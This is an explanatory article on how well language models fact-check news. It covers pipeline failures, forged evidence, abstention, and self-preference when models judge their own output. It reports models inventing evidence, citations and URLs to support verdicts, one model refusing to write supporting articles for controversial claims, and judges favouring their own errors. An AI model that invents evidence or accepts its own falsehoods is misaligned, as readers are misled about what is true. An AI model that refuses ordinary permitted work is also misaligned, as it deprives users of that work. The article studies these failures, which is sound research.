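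Two other projects shaped the method. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia and rewrites each claim to stand alone. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) describes AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of 4,568 real claims, each with clarifying questions and a justification for the verdict. The dataset's four verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last is useful for claims that are accurate but leave out facts that would change a reader's mind.

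### What can go wrong at each step

Splitting a text into claims can lose a qualification. "Critics say Merz may resign" is true if critics say so, but a careless split produces "Merz may resign" or even "Merz will resign". *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test of LLMs on Chinese misinformation, found that many models misread "There is no conclusive evidence that smartphone use causes brain cancer" as a claim that it does.

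The second step depends on the date. If someone reposts the resignation story a year later, "Monday" refers to a different day, and the checker may look for evidence about the wrong event. Models are bad at detecting when their information is out of date. When Guo and colleagues gave each model 200 statements whose truth depends on the date, such as who is president, 75% of the explanations conflicted with the facts.

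A search query can be worded as if the claim were true. A search for "why did Merz resign" favours pages that present his resignation as fact. The retrieved pages may also be about another year or another politician, or come from a satirical site.

A model can misjudge a claim even when it has the right document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, which tested how well the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI summarised documents they were given. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 19.2% of the summaries contained something the document didn't support. These aren't error rates for fact-checking, which is a different task, but a checker that adds a detail to its evidence can reach the wrong answer. Huo describes a similar problem in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Researchers at Washington University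 in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine of the factual claims in these summaries, mostly because the claims had no citation.

A model's explanation of its verdict can also be wrong. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) reports interviews with four professional fact-checkers. One said that models make up arguments and URLs to support the verdict they have given. Another doubted that a model could distinguish what a speaker said from what they meant.

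Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, the checker would handle one claim correctly about 77% of the time. It would get all five claims in the Merz paragraph right only 28% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real failures aren't independent and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier error.

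### Verdicts from memory

When a search finds nothing useful, a model can still answer from what it learned in training. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested how well five models do this without a search tool, using 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had already rated. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". Accuracy covers only the claims on which a model gave a verdict. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

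| Model | No verdict | Accuracy | Right, share of all claims | Wrong, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the claims it decided, but it left so many undecided that it got fewer right in total than GPT-3.5 or the small Llama model. Whether that makes it a worse checker depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A newsroom with staff to follow up the undecided claims would probably want GPT-4o, because it was wrong least often.

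All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts, which make up most invented news, than on claims that expressed an opinion. GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.8% on the first kind and 78.8% on the second. Accuracy also varied by language, with GPT-3.5's error rate ranging from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian.

GPT-4o was right on 80.5% of claims dated after its training data ended and on 72.6% of earlier ones, although it should have less information about recent events. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models' answers depend partly on how plausible or formal a claim sounds. The dataset may also explain the difference, since it takes claims up to 2020 from one collection and later ones from another.

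For CANDY, Guo and colleagues collected about 20,000 true and false claims from Chinese sites that debunk rumours. GPT-4o was less accurate on claims from after its training cut-off, averaging 76.2%, compared with 86.2% on earlier ones. In a comparison by subject, average accuracy across 11 models was lowest for disasters, at 69.0%, and highest for culture, at 82.8%.

CANDY also shows that models can invent evidence when they lack the facts. Annotators examined 22,000 explanations and found flaws in 4,891, most commonly invented evidence. Of the flawed explanations, 4,463 accompanied a wrong verdict. For example, one model said it was no rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government. The police had found that no such case existed.

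When the researchers rephrased claims that had caused errors as questions, the share of GPT-4o's answers containing invented information fell to 14%, and the model more often answered that it didn't know.

People did better with a model's help than alone. Guo and colleagues had 48 participants judge 140 claims, either unaided, with a web search, with GPT-4o, or with both. On the newer claims, undergraduates scored 72.3% unaided, 79.7% with a web search, 78.7% with GPT-4o and 85.0% with both. GPT-4o alone scored 71%. Each combination of education level and method had only three people, so the gap between web search and GPT-4o means little, but participants with both did best at every education level.

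### With an existing fact-check in hand

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". This is a harsh test, since "Mostly True" counts as an error if PolitiFact's rating was "True".

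Without web search, the standard models had an average F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 across PolitiFact's six ratings. Versions built for step-by-step reasoning were barely better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best models reached about 0.9.

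DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models reason well enough and mainly lack access to the right information. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the first six results 98% of the time, so a model could score highly by finding the article and copying the rating. Models with web search could do the same, and about 45% of the GPT search models' answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. Copying a rating would not work for a new story that no one has fact-checked, and the researchers did not test breaking news.

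A model can also reach the right verdict for different reasons than a fact-checker would. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports that three models judged most of ten recent false claims to be incorrect. In the study's main dataset, only 19.0% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched those of human fact-checkers. Another 74.7% differed but had support in the evidence, so disagreement with the humans was usually not an error.

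### Reworded claims

Because checking a claim depends so heavily on finding an existing fact-check, a forger might try to hide a known falsehood by rewording it. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *When Claims Evolve*, using systems that match claims to fact-checks. These systems turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for the fact-checks whose embeddings are closest to the claim's.

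GPT-4o edited the claims in various ways, and a second check discarded edits that the original fact-check no longer applied to. The table shows how much two embedding models' scores changed on a collection of tweets and short fact-checks. The maximum score, 100, means that the right fact-checks always come first.

| Edit | A widely used small model | NV-Embed-v2, built on an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rewriting by an LLM | +1.8 | −0.2 |
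| Many typing errors | −8.4 | 0.0 |
| All names replaced | −9.8 | −0.3 |
| Translation into Nigerian Pidgin | −8.5 | −0.9 |

LLM rewriting did no harm here and slightly helped the small model, perhaps because it tidied up messy tweets. When the fact-checks were full articles, the small model lost 6 to 9 points on rewritten claims, though re-sorting the top 50 results with a second model recovered most of the loss. Replacing every name lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by about 12 points, even after re-sorting.

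Paraphrasing that hides machine authorship from many detectors is a poor way to hide a known false claim from this kind of matching. Changing the person or institution in the story would work better.

Studies differ on when a reworded claim is still the same claim. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of scientific claims, instructed annotators to treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as factually equivalent. But Kaliutau counted shifts in certainty and frequency as changes of meaning. A checker that passes every softened or strengthened version of a claim will look robust by the first standard, but by the second it will be missing changes of meaning.

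### When the search itself is slanted

Some systems search for evidence using model-written text instead of the claim itself. HerO, which came second in a 2024 fact-checking competition, has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, then looks for real text that resembles them. Any bias in the model might also bias the search.

Bakke and Heggelund tested this with a small Llama model and 500 AVeriTeC claims. They had the model write articles that supported each claim, articles that refuted it, and balanced ones, and ran the rest of the system separately on each set. They measured the overlap between two searches as

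J = documents that both searches found / documents that either search found

J ranged from 0.42, for the supporting and refuting articles, to 0.56, so roughly half the evidence changed with the slant of the imaginary article. The verdicts changed far less. With supporting articles, the share of claims the system called "refuted" fell by four percentage points and the share called "supported" rose by four. With the other two sets, no verdict's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

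This is reassuring, but less than it seems. The shares can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions. Bakke and Heggelund describe a false claim about an American politician and hospice fraud that was labelled "refuted" in two versions, "conflicting" in another and "not enough evidence" in the original system. The documents also came from a fixed collection with no fakes added, so the experiment tests a biased search through ordinary evidence, which is a milder problem than forged evidence.

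The model also refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but at least one refuting article for only two. One refusal concerned the claim that 5G causes Covid-19. Such refusals are understandable, but in a system like HerO they make the search less likely to retrieve evidence for a controversial claim that is true.

### Chatbots with web access

Huo reports a test that is closer to what people do. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access.

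On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Muddled answers counted as failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found.

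The AI summaries above search results also debunked the narratives more often than not, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they addressed, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

Every narrative in this test was false, so the test can't measure a false positive rate. The narratives had also spread far enough for NewsGuard to fact-check each one, which probably makes them easier to flag than a new hoax.

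Full Fact's reporters put their questions to the models just before publishing a correction, when checking a claim is harder, and again afterwards. Most of the 39 major errors concerned pictures or videos, but some concerned text. Grok, for instance, took a Manchester council notice about a lease as evidence of preparations for a new government office.

Models' answers often improved after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real corrected its answer after publication, and several answers cited Full Fact's work. But two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, and Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a protest. Grok also stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied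 links to posts instead of the image files.

These results are more consistent than the headlines about them suggest. Chatbots check claims fairly well once a search can find a published refutation, but they are much less reliable before then.

### Fakes among the evidence

A search engine can return the fake itself. Suppose the forger publishes the Merz paragraph on a site that looks like a regional newspaper, and 20 other sites copy it. A checker that searches for the resignation now finds 21 reports. If it counts them as independent sources, the claim looks well supported, although all 21 come from the same fake. The forger can also have an LLM reword each copy so that simple duplicate-detection software misses them.

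Full Fact recorded one such case, in which a Gemini model was asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as proof.

State propaganda works on a larger scale. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the greater danger from generative AI lies in what chatbots absorb and repeat, because state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media. Huo reports that propagandists have used generative AI to publish more articles on at least one pro-Kremlin site. State-aligned sources also appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because obscure topics have fewer good sources,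 which would lead to both more citations of propaganda and more errors. Wack found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

Search systems might make the problem worse if they ranked machine-written pages higher. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Dai and colleagues reported that search models based on neural networks tended to rank LLM rewrites above the human originals when a collection contained both. Older keyword-matching methods did not. The rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, so the experiment shows a bias toward a style of writing and did not directly test how search models rank falsehoods.

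There is some evidence against a large effect in practice. In the NPR and NewsGuard test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. But the test compared sites by who owned them, not by whether a machine had written the pages. None of these studies measured how often a preference for machine-written text changes a fact-checking verdict.

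### Events that nobody has reported

Reporters usually have no reason to write that an event didn't happen, such as a chancellor's resignation, until a rumour that it did has spread. A checker may therefore find no document that contradicts a new fake, and must then decide what the absence of reports means.

That depends on how much coverage a real event would have received. Take someone who starts out thinking a story equally likely to be true or false, and who assumes that a search for a false story finds nothing. If s is the chance that a search would find nothing even though the story is true, then after an empty search

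P(true) = s / (s + 1)

If a chancellor resigned, almost every news outlet in the country would report it within minutes, so an empty search is strong evidence against the story. With s at an invented 0.001, the chance that the story is true falls to about 0.1%. A village council's decision may never reach the web, so an empty search is only weak evidence against it. With s at 0.7, the chance that the story is true is still 41%.

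For the chancellor's resignation, a good answer would be that no news agency or government source reports it, that they would have done so by now, and that the story is therefore probably false. For the council, the checker should say it found nothing either way, and perhaps suggest asking the council. Both answers should give the time of the search, because either could be out of date within hours.

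In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test that rewards this kind of caution. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them. For each event, they gathered the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day and three days after. Human reviewers then decided which claims the evidence could settle at each point.

| Evidence available | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
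|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| On the day | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

"Ambiguous" is the right answer for 84% of claims at the earliest point and 34% at the last, so a checker can't do well by always abstaining or by never abstaining. Qwen3-235B had the best overall score of the 22 models, at 72.4%. Xu and colleagues found that the more capable models often recognised when early evidence was insufficient. Most of the drop in ambiguous claims came by the day of the headline, but these were prominent stories from Google News. Local events would take longer to settle, if they were reported at all.

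Systems differ greatly in how readily they abstain. Without documents, the Llama model in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of claims. With retrieved documents, HerO gave that answer for only 2.4%. Some of this difference is expected, because retrieval is meant to supply the missing evidence. But a search nearly always returns something, and HerO is known to have trouble recognising when the results don't settle the question.

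Many claims stay undecided even when there is plenty of time to check them. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) checked a random sample of atomic claims from an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three model families had written from memory. Evidence from Wikipedia and selected web sources supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted about 1%, and was insufficient to decide 30.5%. The undecided claims probably include both obscure truths and plausible inventions. A checker that accepted every claim it couldn't refute would pass nearly all of the sample.

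Forgers can exploit this by making claims that are hard to check, like the Bundesbank estimate in the Merz paragraph. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven leading models write misleading articles, then checked the articles with a fact-checking agent, a model that searches the web over many steps. Checking cost between three and 169 times as much as writing. Some articles attributed invented findings to real institutions and government agencies, and the agent could not settle those claims without an expert or unpublished data. The checker should mark such claims "undecided", and phoning the institution may be the quickest way for a reporter to get a better answer.

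## Do models miss their own falsehoods?

To find out whether a model is especially likely to miss its own falsehoods, researchers need models to check each other's claims as well as their own. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*.

### Two models check each other's news

The researchers asked both models for news reports and put at least one error about the event, time, place or people into each request. One request was for a story about Kobe Bryant rejoining the Los Angeles Lakers, four years after his death. Another gave the wrong date for Aryna Sabalenka's victory in the 2024 Australian Open final. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims by hand from about 90 finished stories, reworded them to stand alone, and searched the web to check whether they were true. Each model then judged every claim from memory.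 The last column leaves out claims on which the model gave no verdict.

| Writer | Checker | Claims | Wrong verdicts | No verdict | Wrong, share of verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 697 | 33 | 315 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 697 | 12 | 400 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 640 | 9 | 225 | 2.2% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 640 | 15 | 286 | 4.2% |

On each set of claims, the model that wrote them had about twice the error rate of the other model. GPT-4o was also four times as likely to be wrong about its own claims as about GLM-4's. GLM-4's error rate was about the same for both sets, so most of the evidence that models miss their own falsehoods concerns GPT-4o. The pattern was clearer for GLM-4 when the researchers allowed more random variation and took the majority verdict of five attempts, with GLM-4 wrong on 8.0% of its own claims and 4.6% of GPT-4o's, again excluding abstentions.

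These figures combine two kinds of error, accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Among the false claims that received a verdict, GPT-4o accepted 29 of its own 235 (12.3%) and 8 of GLM-4's 320 (2.5%). GLM-4 accepted 10 of its own 263 (3.8%) and 8 of GPT-4o's 157 (5.1%).

The models also judged whole articles, all of which contained false claims. GLM-4 had more obvious trouble with its own articles, calling ten of the 45 accurate, while GPT-4o called only two of the same 45 accurate. The models differed little on GPT-4o's 47 articles, of which GPT-4o called nine accurate and GLM-4 called eight accurate.

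GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, also judged the articles, which gives a small test of whether a model's blind spot extends to related models. GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4 each accepted eight of GPT-4o's articles, but GPT-4 Turbo gave no verdict on ten, and GLM-4 gave none on only one. Excluding abstentions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 22% and GLM-4 accepted 17%. With so few articles, that difference could easily be chance.

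The study is too small and too old to settle the question for current chatbots. Both main models date from 2024, and the table contains only 69 wrong verdicts. Claims from the same story often depend on the same false premise, so one mistake can produce several wrong verdicts. GLM-4 also gave no verdict on 57% of GPT-4o's claims, compared with 45% for GPT-4o, and may have avoided errors by skipping the hardest ones.

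Yao and colleagues supplied the main falsehood in every story, so the test is mostly about falsehoods the models were told to write. The models also invented some details, such as quotations from players, but the results don't separate these from the errors in the requests. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would notice an error it had made by accident.

### What web search changed

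Yao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o Google results for each of its own 697 claims. Correct verdicts rose from 49% to 69% of all claims, and wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%, because the model judged most of the claims it had previously left undecided. Among the claims it judged, its error rate almost doubled, from 8.6% to 15.7%.

Much of the improvement came from answering "false" more often. GPT-4o rejected many more of the 532 false claims, but the number of true claims it accepted fell from 143 to 111 out of 165. A checker that called every claim false would have been right 76% of the time on this set, more often than GPT-4o was with search.

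The search found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them. The researchers suspect that empty results led it to guess that claims were false. Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of its 92 errors and faulty reasoning for 27. In one case, GPT-4o called the claim that Sabalenka was the second seed false, then noted that she ranked second and concluded that the claim was accurate.

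The researchers ran this test only with GPT-4o and its own claims, so it can't show whether search makes a model less likely to miss its own falsehoods in particular.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) later used part of this design. Models changed one fact in a true sentence, such as a musician's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland, and then judged whether the sentence contained misinformation. Despite the paper's title, these are falsehoods the models were told to write. The design makes it clear which detail is false, but such a test can show that a model is worse at spotting its own falsehoods only if models also judge each other's sentences.

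### Why a model might accept its own errors

A model may miss its own falsehoods because it still lacks the knowledge it lacked when it wrote them, as with the chatbots that kept naming Francis as pope after his death. Such gaps were common in Yao and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict on 39% of its own claims from national and international stories and 80% of those from local stories. But GLM-4 failed on 51% and 86% of the same claims, so the missing knowledge isn't necessarily specific to the model that wrote them.

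A model may also invent facts when it lacks knowledge. Guo and colleagues found 9% more invented facts in models' explanations when the claims were newer than their training data.

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the models' failure to flag a fake story about Kobe Bryant's return, since they had information about his death. Familiar wording could be a factor. A model's own phrasing usually has low perplexity when that model scores it, meaning the text is easy to predict, and the model might treat predictable text as more believable. If so, paraphrasing the story should make the model less likely to miss it.

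Models also tend to agree with answers they are shown. This tendency alone would make a checker too lenient towards all errors, so it wouldn't explain why a model accepts its own errors more often than others'. If agreement were the main problem, asking the question again without showing the proposed answer should help.

### Evidence from medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect their own unintended errors. Six small models with public parameters answered questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies in a scan. In a new conversation, each model then saw the image, the question and its answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

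A lenient checker would accept many wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them. The researchers therefore had every model judge its own wrong answers and every other model's, without saying which model had written them, which produced 122,364 judgements. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher, depending on the model, when the answer was its own.

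Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a checker accepts half of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%. Own-error acceptance is a checker's tendency to accept its own wrong answers more often than other models'.

A rough version of the same calculation for the false claims in Yao and colleagues' study gives an odds ratio of 2.0, averaged over the two models. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 to 3.7, and the real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same story aren't independent. The effect is in the same direction in both studies, but the evidence from news is much weaker.

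Jin and colleagues then hid the proposed answer and had the models solve the questions again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter recount of 1,503 wrong answers, the models repeated the same error 75.7% of the time and gave the correct answer 8.3% of the time.

The error usually comes back even when there is no proposed answer to agree with, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. The repetition also suggests a simple reason why models accept their own errors. A checker may work out its own answer and accept the proposed one if the two match. It would then accept its own earlier mistakes more often than another model's, because they would match more often, even if it can't recognise its own writing. Jin and colleagues caution that they haven't identified the mechanism and that answer style may also contribute.

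One experiment tested whether models simply favor their own answers, right or wrong. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, it measured how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models'. Averaged over the six models, this difference was 7.1 percentage points larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. This suggests that models have a particular problem with their own errors, but the average depends heavily on Google's Gemma, at 26 points. The other five models averaged only 3.3 points, and Microsoft's Phi favored its own answers more when they were correct.

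### What might carry over to news

A newsroom's chatbot probably won't accept 71% of its own false claims. In Yao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o could decline to judge a claim, and when it did give a verdict, it accepted only 12.3% of its own false claims. Jin and colleagues' checkers, by contrast, had to accept or reject every answer.

Medical images are also unusually hard for these models. In one comparison, five models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. A model that can't make out a detail in a scan will probably have the same trouble when it looks again, and it has no other source to consult, whereas someone checking a news story can search for documents the writer never had.

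The wrong answers about medical images were also unintended, so for news, these results are more relevant to mistakes, such as naming a former officeholder as the current one, than to hoaxes that a user requested.

### Preferring one's own answers

Researchers have studied a related problem, self-preference, for longer because companies often use LLMs to grade other LLMs. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. It could lead a checker to overlook falsehoods in its own writing, but most studies measure which of two answers a model prefers, not whether it accepts a false claim.

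A model that often picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing the judge with a panel of three other models:

bias = share of comparisons the judge awards itself − share the panel awards it

On general requests, the smallest version of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a bias towards itself of 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less.

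The researchers also tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. The bias of a small Llama 3.1 model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of a larger one from 3.3 to 1.4. This fits the idea that familiar wording makes a model favour its own text, but it isn't a direct test. The researchers didn't measure perplexity in this experiment, and giving both answers one style can also remove differences in tone. Training two different models on the same data reduced the bias of both.

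*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers that two outside models had scored as almost equally good. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times. The baseline is how often the judge chose a given answer when both were by other models. The table shows five of the 20 judges.

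| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. The DeepSeek models span much of this range, so one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's, even within the same family.

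The baseline can't fully separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for their style. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, it will choose its own answers unusually often for that reason alone. The 100 tasks were also mostly ordinary requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, and the scores covered depth and clarity as well as accuracy. A model that prefers its own answers on such tasks might still reject fake news it had written.

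### When a weak judge looks biased

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that much of the measured self-preference is ordinary bad judgement. A model that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, which looks like bias.

Their control replaces the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

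self-preference = chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing another model's inferior answer

The judge compares its own inferior answer with a better one, and compares another model's inferior answer with the same better one. If it chooses its own inferior answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference, because the judge would have made most of those mistakes whoever wrote the answer.

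Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias.

| Judge and task | Chose its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B), general requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
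| Qwen2.5 (32B), general requests | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), truthfulness | 38.4% | +11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), truthfulness | 37.6% | +9.1 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), truthfulness | 28.9% | +12.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The results for general requests use the data that Chen and colleagues released. Without the control, the smallest Qwen model seemed the most biased, but it was close to guessing, and its self-preference disappeared with the control. The 32-billion-parameter version then had the most remaining bias of the Qwen models in this test. A larger model can therefore judge better overall and still favour its own answers more than a smaller one does.

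In the truthfulness results, which are the most relevant to fact-checking, a bias of 9 to 12 points remained in all three models. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, one of the four studies that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, described the opposite preference. Both results are limited because other LLMs decided which answers or summaries were better. The summary tests were also small, with at most 173 comparisons for each model.

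Jin and colleagues also compared models' reactions to their own errors and to other models' errors, yet found a large effect in every model. The results may differ because Jin's checkers saw one answer and had to accept or reject it, while Roytburg and colleagues' judges chose between two answers and could see a better alternative. Asking a chatbot whether a single article is true is closer to the accept-or-reject task.

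A false claim that gets through does that reader the same harm whether the checker favoured its own work or was a weak judge. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing the checker with an equally weak model might remove self-preference but could still let through most of the same errors.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest recent models also overrate their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) introduced a set of tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, including graphic design and planning research projects. Graders applied the same standards as they would to human work. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

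This finding matters because it comes from leading models doing realistic tasks. But a model might make the same choice because it can't recognise better work, even if it doesn't favour its own. Comparing how it judges its own output with how it judges equally flawed work by another model would help to distinguish self-preference from poor judgement.

### Making the checker test a specific detail

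Asking a model to check its answers again can make them less accurate. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers to medical questions over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, while 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had been accepted as correct.

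Step-by-step reasoning is unreliable as well. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the answer that won on most of them. The idea is that a familiar style has less influence when a judge must decide a specific point. The method reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. It could help an editor comparing two drafts, but someone with a single suspicious article has nothing to compare it with.

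Jin and colleagues' own remedy, MirageCheck, makes a model look for a detail that could prove its answer wrong. When the model has accepted an answer, MirageCheck adds three steps:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which provides a rival. It then writes a neutral question about the detail in the image that would distinguish the two answers.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
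3. The model receives that observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which one it had accepted, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if the model chooses the same answer.

For example, the accepted answer might place an abnormality in the left lung and the rival answer in the right. The neutral question would be "Which side is the abnormality on?", and the model would have to answer it before seeing either option.

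| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-checking | 73% | 84% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% |

These are averages over six models and five datasets. The column for correct answers is calculated from the error rates and balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing would give 50%. It rose from 55.5% with ordinary self-checking to 61.2% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck catches many more errors but also rejects many more correct answers. On the dataset of expert-level questions, its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary self-checking.

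The best earlier method in the comparison, which had the model describe the image before seeing the proposed answer, accepted 59% of wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy was 57.8%, so MirageCheck's advantage was fairly small by that measure.

When Jin and colleagues used MirageCheck in the five rounds of revision, average accuracy stayed at about 41% instead of declining. The share of initially wrong answers that the model accepted at some point fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, but MirageCheck corrected few errors overall.

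In a smaller experiment, extra evidence helped models only when it was relevant to the claim. Five models judged whether a marked box lay in a particular half of an image. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant.

Jin and colleagues did not test MirageCheck on news, but the procedure is easy to adapt. To check the story about Sabalenka, someone could ask, "On what date was the 2024 Australian Open women's final?" in a new conversation and save the answer before showing the checker the article. In Chain-of-Verification, a similar 2024 method that Jin and colleagues describe, a model writes fact-checking questions about a draft, answers them in separate contexts and then revises the draft.

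A new conversation keeps the article's wording and proposed date from influencing the answer, but it gives the model no new information. If the model learned the wrong date in training, it will probably repeat it. To catch that error, the checker needs to take the date from the tournament's records or another reliable document.

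## Does a checker from another company help?

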